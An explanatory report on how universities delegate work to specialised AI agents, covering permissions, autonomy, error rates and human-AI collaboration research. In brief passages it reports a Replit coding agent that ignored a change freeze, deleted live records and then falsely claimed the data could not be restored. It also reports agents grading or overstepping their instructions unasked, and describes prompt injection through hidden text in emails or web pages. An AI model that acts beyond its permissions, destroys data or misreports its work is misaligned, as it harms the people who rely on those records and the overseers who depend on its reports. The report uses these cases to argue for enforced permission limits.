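# Specialised AI agents working with faculty and administrators in universities: dividing the work, delegating it and overseeing it

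## How universities work and what AI agents are

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to plan steps, use tools such as databases or email, check the results and continue until a task is complete. Universities are beginning to give agents defined jobs such as answering enquiries, preparing advising sessions, drafting feedback, proposing marks and processing records. An agent confined to one such job is a specialised agent. The people who already do this work have very different amounts of authority. A teaching assistant may propose a mark that only an instructor can make final, and a records clerk may enter that mark but not change it. How much of a job an agent can take over therefore depends on how the university assigns authority as well as on the software.

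### Who does what in a university

Faculty are the academics who teach and do research. They design courses, set assignments and award marks. In large courses they rely on teaching assistants (TAs), who are students or junior employees that mark work and give feedback under an instructor's authority. Advisers help students choose courses and stay on track for a degree. Some universities employ professional advisers, while others leave the job to faculty.

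The registrar's office keeps the official record of enrolment and results, applies the rules on deadlines and prerequisites, and certifies that a student has earned a degree. Admissions officers read applications. Financial aid officers work out what support a student qualifies for. In the United States, federal law lets them adjust individual cases, such as when a parent has lost a job. Much of the work in these offices is repetitive and rule-bound, but the rules fit a minority of cases badly.

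Committees handle much of the rest. A misconduct panel hears cases of suspected cheating, a curriculum committee approves new courses, and in Britain an examination board confirms marks before they become final. Americans call the wider division of authority among a university's governing board, administration and faculty "shared governance".

### Delegation among people

Delegation means giving another party a task, or the authority to make a decision, while someone remains answerable for the result. Universities depend on it. In a course with several hundred students, the instructor typically writes a marking guide, the teaching assistants mark a few scripts together to agree on standards, and each then marks a share alone. The instructor checks a sample and the borderline cases, then submits the marks. A student can dispute a mark with the instructor, who is responsible for it even if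 a teaching assistant gave it. In admissions offices, junior readers often summarise or score files for a committee. In academic appointments, a committee makes a recommendation to a dean, who decides.

The person who gives final approval checks more of the work in some of these arrangements than in others. An instructor who signs off on three hundred scripts may have read thirty of them, and a dean seldom repeats a committee's work. Instructors can rely on TAs partly because they can ask a TA why an essay got 58, and the TA can tell them that question 4 makes no sense.

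Handing work to a TA also trains the TA. *AI Agents in Higher Education* (Burley, 2025), a white paper from the Applied Ethics Center at the University of Massachusetts Boston and the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, argues that graduate students have relied on such routine tasks to learn how to teach and to form ties with mentors. If a university gives the marking to software, graduate students lose those opportunities unless the university provides them some other way.

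### How an agent works

An instructor who uses Canvas, a widely used course platform, can now type a request such as "grant this student an extension" and leave the clicking to an agent. Ryan Lufkin of Instructure, the company that makes Canvas, described the result in the Center for Digital Education's *AI Agents in Education*: the agent changes the due date, sets up a reminder for the student a day before it, and reminds the instructor to grade the late work separately. Lufkin listed the outcomes and not the machinery, but agents of this type generally run in a loop. With invented details, a run might go like this:

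1. The instructor's sentence, the goal, goes to an AI model together with instructions about its role and a list of the tools available to it.
2. The model writes a plan: find the student, find the assignment, change the date, schedule the reminders.
3. The model produces a tool call, which is a request in a fixed format, here a search of the class list for "Maria Lopez". The model itself only generates text. An ordinary program around it, known as a scaffold, reads the request and carries it out.
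4. The scaffold passes the result back to the model as more text. This is the observation, and it shows two students with that name.
5. The model corrects the plan. It puts a question to the instructor, gets an answer, changes the date, reads the assignment back to confirm the change, and goes on to the reminders.

The loop lets agents carry out long tasks, but errors can build up along the way. Nate Ober of Amazon Web Services, which sells the computing services that many agents run on, told the Center for Digital Education that the margin of error compounds with each step. If each step succeeds independently with probability *p*, a run of *n* steps succeeds with probability *p*ⁿ. At 95% per step, ten steps all succeed about 60% of the time; at 99%, about 90%. Real agents can do better, because a failed step often returns an error message and the agent can try again. But some mistakes return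 no error message, as when an agent saves an extension for the wrong Maria Lopez and receives the usual confirmation.

Chatbots that only answer questions and fixed automation are older kinds of software that do similar work to AI agents. Fixed automation follows rules that a programmer wrote in advance, such as sending email B if a form is missing on 1 March. Ohio State University's *Agentic AI in Higher Education* (2025) contrasts agents, which choose their own sub-goals and sequence of actions, with "single-task rule engines". *Hello Education. Meet Agents*, a newsletter from OpenAI, which sells agents to universities, compares agents with chatbots using the example of a student who asks how to appeal a financial aid decision. A chatbot explains the procedure. An agent could retrieve the policy, identify the missing documents, prepare a summary of the case, draft the next message and route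 everything to the right office. In OpenAI's description, staff still make the decision.

People use the word "agent" loosely. The Center for Digital Education's article on agents gives two administrative successes from 2023. The Illinois Institute of Technology automated transcript processing and cut the time from roughly a month to a day. Highline College, in Washington state, introduced a tracker for financial aid applications, and enquiries about application status fell by 75%. The article cites no independent evaluation for either figure. It also does not describe a model that plans and corrects itself in either system, so both look more like fixed automation. Where the rules are clear and rarely change, fixed automation is easier to test than an agent and behaves the same way every time.

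### Where an agent's action takes effect

Canvas is a learning management system, the software that holds a university's courses, assignments, deadlines and marks. The student record system is the university's official database of enrolment, results, fees and aid. The two often exchange data, and a mistake in the student record system usually does more harm than one in Canvas.

A deadline extension in Canvas affects one assignment in one course, and the instructor can undo it. Marks there are often provisional until the instructor submits a final grade to the registrar. A change in the student record system has wider effects. If an agent wrongly drops a student from a course, the student may fall below full-time enrolment, which can reduce their aid and, for an international student in the United States, endanger their visa. Staff can restore the database entry in a minute, but a missed aid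 payment may take weeks to sort out. An agent that can only read these systems and give a person a draft is much less risky than one that can also change records.

### A scale of autonomy

Burley's white paper sorts university AI by how much it does without human intervention. Non-autonomous systems work in the background on narrow tasks with goals that people set, such as scheduling, purchasing, or flagging students at risk of failing. Hybrid systems deal directly with students and staff, and people set the overall goal without specifying every step. They include tutoring systems, feedback tools and chatbots such as Georgia State University's "Pounce", which answers questions about enrolment and financial aid and leaves those it cannot resolve to staff. Autonomous systems would complete whole tasks with little human involvement. Burley imagines a "grad student in a box" that handles grading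 and routine communication.

The white paper treats these as points on a continuum, and it uses Pounce as an example of both a hybrid and early partial autonomy. A bigger limitation is that the scale measures independence but shows little about the stakes. Burley puts admissions analytics at the non-autonomous end and considers existing rules on privacy and bias adequate for it. Yet a background model that ranks applicants can influence a consequential decision, meaning one that changes a person's standing, such as admission, a final mark, aid or a misconduct finding. A fully autonomous agent that books seminar rooms can do little harm. A university needs to know both how independently a system acts and what is at stake before deciding how closely to oversee it.

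### What agents could do by late 2026

In 2025 Burley called autonomous systems in higher education "more of an aspiration than a reality". That quickly became outdated as a description of what the technology can do.

The best-known measure comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, gives the same tasks to an agent, and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the time people needed. The agent's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which it has a 50% chance of success. The horizon measures difficulty rather than the agent's speed, and agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. GPT-5, which METR added to its chart in August 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. By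 May 2026 METR was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

METR then added longer and more open-ended tasks, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported the results on 20 November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news outlet The Information, reported that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The doubling time is more certain than the task length. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a plausible systematic error could shift the task lengths by a factor of 2.3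 in either direction, so "several days" is a safer estimate than "a week". Even so, the tasks agents can finish have grown from a couple of hours to days since the year of the white paper.

This horizon does not mean that an agent can do several days of a registrar's work. METR's established tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and success criteria that a computer can check. METR compares its agents to a new hire or freelancer who lacks context, whereas an experienced aid officer is valuable largely for knowing the context. A horizon at 50% reliability is also of little use to an office that must get nearly every record right. METR publishes an 80% horizon too, but not a 99% one, which would take many more tasks to measure.

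AI models do less well on tasks that require judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, a task similar to marking essays. METR staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, although newer models had moved from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" on that kind of task within a year. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met its standard for an employee.

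The 2025 account needs correcting for long, well-specified tasks whose results can be checked, and a fair amount of university administration could be set up as tasks of this kind. Burley also wrote that a system able to handle complex, policy-sensitive decisions alone was still a projection, and the late-2026 results give no strong reason to revise that view.

### How far universities have gone

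Ordinary AI use is now common among academics. The Digital Education Council's *AI in Higher Education Global Survey 2026* (2026) drew 45,398 responses from students and faculty in 35 countries. It found that 77% of faculty use AI in teaching, up from 61% a year earlier, and 88% of students use it in learning. Faculty use is much lower in the United States and Canada, at 54%. The share of faculty there who expect to use AI in future fell from 76% to 67%, and 43% of students there would support an institution-wide ban.

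These figures provide almost no information about agents, because the survey question was "Have you used / are you using AI in your teaching?" and an instructor who had once used a chatbot to write quiz questions could truthfully answer yes. AI use organised by the institution is much less common. Only 15% of students reported AI in many of their courses, and 43% reported it in none.

Agents are mostly at the pilot stage. The Center for Digital Education describes them as "still in a trial phase" across universities, with pilots in advising and tutoring. Nicole Engelbert of Oracle, which sells student record systems, told the same outlet that "we are in the earliest days" and advised scepticism about claims of pervasive use. Most of the people quoted there work for vendors, but vendors have little reason to understate their market, so Engelbert's caution deserves more weight than Lufkin's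 claim that the Canvas agent takes "a fraction of the time". Instructure's agent is already a product, but its presence in Canvas is not evidence of how many instructors use it.

The software in routine service tends to be simpler: chatbots like Pounce, with staff behind them, and automated processing of the Illinois kind.

Campus Technology's *AI Leads 2027 Educause Top 10* (2026) reported that AI had reached first place in the annual list of issues from Educause, the association for technology in higher education. But Palmer (2026), reporting from the association's conference in *Technology Officers Navigating ‘Age of Perpetual Change’*, counted working out where AI adds value among university technology leaders' most pressing problems, which suggests that they do not yet depend on it. Some of the hesitation is about who decides how AI is adopted. An instructor quoted by McLean (2026),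 in *How to navigate AI adoption*, said that AI "can't just be implemented one way from the top".

Businesses may be adopting agents faster than universities. Campus Technology's *Agentic AI Moves from Pilot Phase to Production* (2026) covered a Caylent survey in which enterprises were already running agents in production, with strict limits on their autonomy. Caylent sells AI services, so it has an interest in that finding. Neither the Digital Education Council's adoption figures nor the Educause ranking shows how many universities use agents in daily service, so the judgement that most are still at the pilot stage relies on people close to the field, many of whom sell the products.

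## What makes an AI agent specialised

The same AI model can answer a question about library fines, rewrite a syllabus or draft a letter to an applicant. A university turns it into a specialised agent by limiting its role, knowledge, tools and permissions. Its role is the job described in its instructions. Its knowledge is the documents and records supplied to it. Its tools are the actions the scaffold offers, such as searching a catalogue or sending a message. Its permissions are what the university's systems allow it to do with those tools.

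### Why a role description is not enough

An AI library assistant might have instructions to answer questions about loans and fines and to refer everything else to staff. It has the loan rules, a catalogue search and a tool for renewing books. If unpaid fines block students from enrolling, the IT department might want the agent to lift those blocks. The quickest way is to give it an account that can write to the student record system, but that account may also let it drop a student from a course. The agent would then no longer be specialised in practice, even though its instructions still describe a library assistant.

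Instructions are a weak limit on an agent because the model usually follows them but can ignore them. *Authorization you build*, a set of UT Austin lecture slides from autumn 2026, describes a July 2025 case in which an agent on the coding platform Replit was building software for the business community SaaStr. Despite repeated instructions to change nothing, the agent ran a destructive command that wiped live records on about 1,200 executives and as many companies. It then falsely reported that nobody could restore the data. The slides attribute the failure to a change freeze "expressed as words the model could ignore", combined with a credential that gave access to the live database. A check in code would have rejected the command whatever the model had generated.

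Outsiders can also redirect an agent by hiding a sentence in an email or web page, because the agent receives what it reads as text, just like its instructions. According to Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026), OpenAI has protections against this in its own agents but accepts that they only reduce the risk.

Restricting what an agent knows works better for records than for general facts. An agent cannot leak a file it could never open, but its model keeps whatever it learned in training, so a library agent without the local loan rules may confidently give another university's rules instead.

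Tools vary widely in how much they let an agent do. A "renew this loan" tool does one thing, whereas a web browser signed in as an instructor can open every page the instructor can. University of Missouri System's *AI Agents* relays a report that Comet, a browser with a built-in agent, logged into Canvas and began grading and writing feedback without being asked. The report is second-hand, but the access it describes is ordinary. The University of Iowa warns that students who give such tools their login create a security risk and break its policy on the use of technology.

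The University of Iowa already has a better model for a library assistant in the permissions it gives people. Its *ICON Roles and Rights* lists a "Library Reserve" role that can manage course files and pages, and a teaching assistant role that can also manage grades, quizzes and discussions. An agent given only the library role could post a reading list but could not change a grade, even if someone tricked it into trying.

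### Whose permissions the agent uses

Software companies have settled this in different ways. Here, *U* is what the person making the request is allowed to do, and *A* is what the university has allowed the agent to do.

- **The user's permissions, *U*.** The Canvas agent works this way. In Instructure's *Why You'll Love IgniteAI Agent*, the company promises that it "can do anything you're able to do in Canvas".
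- **The agent's own permissions, *A*.** OpenAI gives each agent on Frontier, its workplace platform, an identity of its own with explicit permissions.
- **Only what both may do, *U* ∩ *A*.** Microsoft runs an agent's task in its Business Central software with the intersection of the two sets.

Under *U*, an agent with a narrow job gains broad permissions whenever someone with broad permissions uses it. Under *A*, a student employee could get a records agent to look up an address that the employee has no right to see, unless the agent also checks who is asking. The intersection avoids both problems. For example, an extension agent without permission to edit marks could not edit them for an instructor who has that permission. However, someone has to work out and maintain *A* for every agent.

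### A deadline extension, step by step

The Canvas extension from the previous section shows how much access a small job needs. The steps are below, with the permissions as they appear in Instructure's *Manage Assignments and Quizzes* and *Canvas Course Role Permissions*.

| Step | What has to happen in Canvas | Permission |
|---|---|---|
| Find the student | Search the class list | Users – view list |
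| Find the assignment | Open the course's list of assignments | Course Content – view |
| Change the date | Set a later due date for one student | Assignments and Quizzes – edit, plus Users – view list |
| Schedule the reminder | Message the student a day before the new date | Conversations – send messages to individual course members |
| Prompt separate marking | Put a note in the instructor's personal calendar | No course permission |

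Ryan Lufkin of Instructure described the two reminders but not how they work, so the last two rows give the most likely interpretation. If the student's reminder were an event in the course calendar, the agent would need "Course Calendar – add / edit / delete" instead.

The agent also asks the instructor for approval before it acts. According to Instructure's *IgniteAI Agent Release Notes (2026-03-23)* (2026), it shows a draft of the action and where it will take effect, with buttons to approve or reject it. The agent gives a further warning before it overwrites existing content, and summarises the approved action afterwards.

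No step in the table needs the "Grades – edit" permission, but instructors have it by default, and the agent works with the instructor's permissions. Instructure has chosen to prevent the agent from changing grades in the gradebook, and lists this among the agent's deliberate limits in *What IgniteAI Agent Can't Do*. Canvas locks "Grades – edit" off for course designers, so a designer's agent could not change a grade even if Instructure removed that limit.

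The permission to change the date also allows much more than the job requires. "Assignments and Quizzes – edit" covers publishing and unpublishing assignments and setting the weights of assignment groups. An agent with just enough access to move Maria Lopez's deadline could therefore change how much the coursework counts toward the grade of everyone in the class. A developer can prevent this with a narrower tool that accepts only a student, an assignment and a new due date.

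These limits can change after a university has approved a product. In spring 2026, Instructure said its agent could not yet carry out bulk operations across many courses or connect to outside tools. ListEdTech's *InstructureCon 2026* (2026) describes an agent that, by the company's summer conference, could restructure modules across 50 courses at once and connect to other companies' software. The agent's role had barely changed, but a university that assessed the spring version would have assessed a much less powerful agent.

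### How errors build up, and what checks do

If each step is 99% reliable, ten independent, uncorrected steps all succeed about 90% of the time. At 95% reliability per step, they all succeed about 60% of the time. The five-step extension succeeds about 95% and 77% of the time at those reliabilities, so a department that grants 200 extensions a term would get about ten wrong at the higher reliability and about 45 at the lower. Nate Ober of Amazon Web Services suggested to the Center for Digital Education that universities consider the consequences of being wrong 10% of the time, which is about the failure rate of the ten-step run at 99%. Ober considers a slightly worse course suggestion tolerable, but not a wrong financial aid amount.

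Checks between steps change the sum. Suppose each attempt at a step succeeds with probability *p*, and a check catches a share *c* of the errors, never rejects correct work, and makes the agent redo the step until it passes. The step then ends correctly with probability

*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *c*)).

With *p* = 0.95 and a check that catches four errors in five, this comes to 0.95/0.96, or about 99%. Ten such steps all succeed about 90% of the time, compared with 60% without the check. So a check that misses one error in five does as much good as switching to a model that makes a fifth as many errors.

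A single check at the end that catches four in five failed runs does almost as well (88%), provided the agent can start over. It takes more work, about 15 steps on average compared with fewer than 11, and it comes too late if the agent has already emailed a student.

All of this assumes that the check does not share the agent's mistake, but often the check does share it. If the agent chose the wrong Maria Lopez, reading the due date back would not reveal the error, but comparing her student number with the one in the original request would. Real errors also cluster. Misidentifying one student makes both the date and the reminder wrong, and because they agree with each other, the run looks fine.

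The UT Austin slides recommend checking the system itself, because an agent's own report "is not evidence". In one of their examples, an agent prepares a make-up quiz for a single student, open from 5:40 to 6:30 pm. The instructor approves that exact proposal. Just before publishing, the software confirms that the quiz is still unpublished and that nobody has attempted it. If either has changed, it stops and prepares a new proposal for approval.

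### A proposal for a whole university

Sudarshan, Sisodia and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Ecosystems in Higher Education*, propose a design in which specialised agents cover most of a university. The group, based mainly at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, sorts them by whom they serve:

- Learning agents answer students' questions, build study schedules and recommend material.
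- Teaching agents prepare lesson plans and quiz questions, draft feedback and help with assessment.
- Institutional agents handle routine enquiries, timetables and room bookings, and predict which students are at risk.

A coordination layer connects the agents and sits between the screens people use and the university's data. It works much like a coordinating agent, which splits a request into parts, passes them to specialised agents and combines the results. In a hypothetical example, a learning agent detects that a student has missed three quizzes, a teaching agent drafts a note to the instructor, and an institutional agent finds a free advising appointment. The design also includes agents for accessibility and wellbeing, because the group wants support for students with special educational needs built in from the start.

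Nobody has tested the design as a whole. Sudarshan and colleagues call it a "forward-looking perspective" and ask for studies in real institutions. About 52% of the studies they reviewed covered single-task tools, 28% single agents and 12% systems of several agents. Only about 8% covered the coordinated, self-directing systems they favour, and much of that work is still at the prototype stage. One advising system in their review splits the work among agents that extract information, rewrite the query, draft an answer and check its quality. Eight advisers tried it, but it had not been deployed in practice.

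They treat the shortage of integrated platforms as "strong empirical support" for building them, but the shortage shows only that few people have built one, not whether a university that had one would be better run.

The categories are also too broad to count as specialisation in the sense used here. An institutional agent that answers enquiries needs the published rules, while one that predicts failure needs every student's marks. These should be separate agents with separate permissions. The wellbeing agents are a harder case because they would look for signs of stress, which a coordination layer could pass to an agent that helps with assessment. Sudarshan and colleagues list privacy and data governance among the challenges but define their agents by function, so a university adopting the design would have to write the permissions itself.

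### The case for narrow agents

Narrow agents are easier to test. If an agent handles *n* representative cases without an error, its true error rate is below roughly 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. So handling 300 extension requests correctly, including awkward ones with duplicate names, would support a claim of at least 99% reliability on extensions. An office could assemble 300 past requests in a week or so. A general agent would need a similar set for every kind of job it might take on, including some that nobody will have thought of.

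They also fit a long-standing rule of computer security called least privilege, which is to give each person or program only the access its job requires. In May 2026, according to ListEdTech, an attacker sent Instructure a support ticket containing malicious code, which ran in a support employee's browser when the employee opened the ticket. The attacker obtained an API key, a credential that programs use to reach Canvas, and began downloading data. No AI agent was involved, but an agent's key can leak in the same way, and the damage then depends on what the key gives access to. A Canvas report that La Salle University listed for release in October 2026 shows administrators which functions each key has used, and so which keys have more access than they need.

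The other advantage is a clear owner. If an agent only processes transcript requests, the registrar is the obvious person to answer for it, and the registrar's staff can recognise a wrong result. When six offices share an agent, each may have good reason to think that another office is responsible for a given mistake.

### The case against them

A student's problem can involve several university offices at once. Imagine a student whose father has died and who writes to four courses, the aid office and student housing. Six narrow agents could each handle the message correctly, yet all ask for the same death certificate, and none would have enough information to suggest a leave of absence. The Decoder reports OpenAI's more general argument that isolated agents lack the context to do their jobs well and that each new one adds complexity. OpenAI made this argument while launching Frontier, its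 product for connecting agents, but the argument can be judged on its merits.

Handovers can fail too, and the risk accumulates with each one. If a case passes between agents five times and each transfer keeps the important details 98% of the time, about one case in ten loses an important detail. Splitting up a job can therefore offset the reliability gained by making each part simpler.

General models also improve quickly, and a university that buys a specialised product gets the vendor's choice of model, which may be old. According to Instructure's *IgniteAI Agent Release Notes (2026-03-30)* (2026), the Canvas agent ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2, a 2024 model that several stronger generations had already overtaken. Instructure has also moved away from very narrow tools. On EdTech's *Instructure Releases the IgniteAI Agent* describes the company's strategy as one agent that takes requests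 from anywhere in Canvas, instead of a separate rubric generator and feedback tool.

This last objection is weaker than it looks, because a narrow agent can still use a strong model. A university can limit the best general model available to a tool that only changes due dates. Better models are a good reason to stop buying a separate product for every task, but they do little to justify wider permissions, since a more capable agent with a registrar's access can also do more damage when it goes wrong. Lost context is the more serious problem, and fixing it means letting agents share information that the limits were meant to keep separate.

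### One agent for a whole degree

Peter Cornillon and Prof X Prochaska take the opposite approach in EDUCAUSE Review's *The Agentic Professor* (2026). Their "Agentic Professor" is a single AI instructor that stays with a student across courses and years, remembers how the student learns and connects one subject to another. They offer it as a thought experiment, not a forecast.

The idea grew out of a first-year course on emerging technologies that one of them taught at the University of Rhode Island. Guest lecturers drifted towards whatever they found most interesting, and a single instructor could not be an expert in everything from robotics to synthetic biology. The abstract of a preprint of *The Agentic Professor* connects the idea to Benjamin Bloom's "2 sigma" problem, named after his finding that individually tutored students scored about two standard deviations above those in ordinary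 classes. Few universities could afford a human tutor for every student. An agent with a long memory might provide some of that attention, and the bereaved student would have to explain things only once.

Commercial products already have some of the features a specialised agent needs. OpenAI's *Introducing dots*, published on 29 September 2026, announced "always-on agents" that keep working between conversations. They run on their own cloud computers and use the applications a user connects, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Introduces Dots, AI Agents that Continue Working Between User Conversations* (2026). OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes custom rules that users can set for their dots and a separate check that runs before a dot acts. OpenAI is also piloting specialist dots for organisations, with their own identities and credentials,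 so an always-on agent can still have a narrow job.

Disconnecting an application from such an agent only partly protects a user's privacy. According to Campus Technology, a dot can then read nothing new from the application but keeps the information already in its context. In October 2026, users could not inspect or directly edit individual memories. They could delete the whole dot, but the files and conversations it had created would remain.

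This would matter much more in an Agentic Professor. A student might mention depression to it in the first year and ask it for help with a thesis in the third. Human lecturers mostly don't know what happened in a student's other courses, which gives someone who started badly a fresh chance. Cornillon and Prochaska also imagine AI that evaluates complex work, and such an agent would be assessing a student while holding a record of their private conversations over several years.

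Control also gets harder. In OpenAI's tests, dots overstepped the scope of their instructions more often as other tasks piled up in between, Campus Technology reports. Those tests did not involve tutoring, but a degree contains many intervening tasks. Since 2 December 2026, a dot has been able to sign in to websites with saved passwords once the user agrees. Xcelcor points out that it then stays signed in until the session expires, so one approval could cover an afternoon's activity in a student record system.

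It is also unclear who in a university would be in charge of an Agentic Professor. A lecturer can correct an agent that serves one course, but no lecturer has authority over an agent that teaches in thirty courses. The department, the registrar and the vendor would each control part of it. The preprint's abstract lists the boundary "between delegation and governance" among the questions the idea raises.

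A university could hold the student's long-term record itself, let the student read and correct it, and give each course's agent only the part that course needs. The thesis agent would have the student's earlier essays but nothing about the student's depression, unless the student chose to share it. This would lose some of the continuity that makes the Agentic Professor attractive, and students would have to make more of the connections between their courses themselves.

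## Ways to divide work between agents and staff

Besides limiting an agent's permissions, a university has to decide how much of a job to give it. The agent can take over a whole task, handle only the easy cases, prepare work for a person to decide on, or do the same work as a person so that someone can compare the results. Many offices will combine these approaches.

### Four divisions

A records office that divides work by task might let an agent issue every enrolment certificate while clerks do everything else. This saves the most time because no clerk handles the certificates, but it also means no clerk notices mistakes. If the certificates start to show last year's term dates, the office may first hear about it from a student's landlord. The clerks also get out of practice. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* reports an experiment in which thirty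 people ran a simulated control task. They benefited most when the computer carried out the actions for them, but only while it worked normally. When the automation failed, people who no longer carried out the actions themselves found it harder to recover.

When work is divided by case, the agent handles easy requests and passes hard ones to staff. This saves staff most of the time they spend on routine requests, but it makes their day more demanding because every case that reaches them is difficult. It fails when a hard case looks easy, such as when a student who asks how to drop a course is about to lose their housing.

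Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tested a version of this on questions about general knowledge, long documents and deception. They used answers from GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, when its confidence was high and people's answers when it was low. On 952 test questions, the model alone got 68.9% right, the majority vote of the human raters got 49.9%, and the best combination got 69.3%. The study was far too small to distinguish that gain from chance. People were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of questions, so even perfect sorting would have reached about 78%. The model's confidence was also a poor guide to which questions to give to people. The raters were members of the public, and registrar's staff would probably do better on their own cases. But because confidence was a poor guide, there is good reason to sort cases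 by facts that ordinary software can test, such as whether the student has a visa or whether more than $500 is at stake.

When work is divided by stage, the agent drafts and a person decides. This saves drafting time and keeps a person responsible for the result. The saving is often smaller than it looks, because checking a summary properly means reading what it summarises. The danger is that people approve whatever the agent drafts. Xu and colleagues showed people a model's two most likely answers, with explanations, on the 122 test questions where the model was least confident. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the model alone at 37.7%. It rose by 17.4 percentage points where the model was right, but by only 5.3 points where the model was wrong, which was not statistically significant. People also tended to stick with the first suggestion even when the second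 was correct.

Double work means that the agent and a person each do the whole job and someone examines the differences. It saves no time, but a university would use it to reduce errors. If an aid officer and an agent each get 5% of cases wrong, independently, both are wrong in one case in 400. Only one of them is wrong in about one case in ten, and those cases need a second look. Double work catches fewer errors when the two make the same mistakes. If half of the agent's errors fall on cases the officer also gets wrong, both are wrong in one case in 40.

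The officer also has to finish their own answer before seeing the agent's, or the arrangement becomes division by stage with extra work. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) describes the gains from statistically combining independent human and AI judgements as well documented. If people instead work from the AI's output, researchers understand much less about when the combination helps.

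### Theories of who should do what

Engineers had to divide work between people and machines in cockpits and control rooms long before universities did. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) splits a job into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Designers can automate each function to a different degree, from fully manual to fully automatic. In an appeal against a late fee, for example, software could collect the payment history, a person could decide whether to refund the fee, and software could then post any refund. Parasuraman and colleagues stressed that automation changes the work people do as well as replacing some of it, which is how clerks lose practice at tasks they used to do themselves.

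The model describes a design better than it predicts how staff will behave under it. Jamieson and Skraaning, who study how people work with automation, agreed with a critic that models based on how people process information may not describe operators in complex systems. For example, the four functions don't account for a queue at the door and two people off sick in an aid office the week before term.

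In *Ask not what AI can do, but what AI should do*, Lubars and Tan (2019) studied how much of a task people want to hand over to AI. They collected about 1,000 responses from online workers in the United States, covering 100 tasks from jury duty to scheduling a meeting. Each person rated one task on motivation, difficulty, risk and trust, then chose how much of it AI should do, on a scale from 1 (none) to 4 (all). On average, respondents did not favour full automation for any of the 100 tasks, and the most common choice was for a person to lead with AI assisting.

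Willingness to delegate correlated most strongly with trust in the machine's ability (0.52 to 0.59). Respondents were less willing to delegate tasks that needed social skills (correlations of about −0.3). The medical tasks are especially relevant to advising. Respondents were less willing to delegate explaining the diagnosis and treatment to a patient than making the diagnosis. For cancer, the average scores were 1.4 for explaining and 2.0 for diagnosing. Only about five people rated each version of a task, so the individual scores are unreliable, but the order was the same for flu, depression and cancer.

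Lubars and Tan found no statistically significant correlation between risk and willingness to delegate after correcting for the number of tests. A university that relied only on people's preferences could therefore delegate a dangerous task. The survey also predates the chatbots that have changed what many people expect of AI.

In *Future of Work with AI Agents*, Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,500 workers in 104 US occupations about 844 tasks from their own jobs, and asked 52 AI experts to judge what agents could do. Their Human Agency Scale runs from H1, where an agent does the task alone, through H3, an equal partnership, to H5, where the agent cannot function without continuous human involvement. Workers favoured automating 46.1% of the tasks, mostly to free time for more valuable work. H3 was the most commonly desired level in 47 occupations. For almost half of the tasks,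 workers wanted more human involvement than the experts considered necessary. Interpersonal communication most clearly distinguished the tasks that workers placed at H5.

Shao and colleagues then sorted tasks into four zones by whether agents can do them and whether workers want to hand them over. Tasks that agents can do are in the green-light zone if workers want to be rid of them and the red-light zone if workers want to keep them. The other two zones cover work that agents cannot yet do well. The experts rated agents' abilities in early 2025, so many tasks will have since moved into the first two zones. Workers' preferences may have changed less, although some workers may have hidden their real views for fear of losing their jobs. The survey also asked the people who do the work, and a student affected by an adviser's least favourite task might rate it differently.

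### Do people and AI do better together?

Preferences cannot show which arrangement produces better work. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, was for a time the standard reference on that question. It measured differences with Hedges' *g*, roughly the gap between two averages in standard deviations. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone (*g* = −0.23). By that second comparison, the combinations did worse on decisions (−0.27) and slightly better on creating content (0.19), though the gain could have been chance.

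The result of combining people and AI depended heavily on which was better alone. In one experiment on fake hotel reviews, AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and the two together 69%. On bird photographs, AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 81%, and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to overrule the AI.

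In more than 95% of the systems in that review, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, so the review largely tested division by stage. Only three experiments assigned separate sub-tasks to people and AI in advance. Their average effect was positive (0.22), but the uncertainty range extended from a clear loss to a large gain.

In October 2026, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, reported a much larger successor, limited to generative AI. They used AI agents to find, screen and read the studies. Across 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, people with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53). In the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, the combination again did worse than the better of the two alone, by a wider margin than before (*g* = −0.35). Combinations tended to do better on both comparisons in experiments with some division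 of labour, such as people and AI handling different sub-tasks. This fits a tentative suggestion in the 2024 review, but those experiments may also have differed from the rest in other ways. Vaccaro and colleagues call the finding exploratory, and they checked only 30 papers by hand at each step.

In contrast, *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) found that people working with GPT-4o, a model several generations old by then, answered more questions correctly than GPT-4o alone. They also improved on questions that the AI could not solve by itself, so they were doing more than copying its answers. The paper attributes this to skill in drawing out useful answers, checking for errors and judging when to rely on the AI. Training staff might therefore change the average result. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, which revisited the studies in the 2024 review,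 also argues for helping people learn through feedback.

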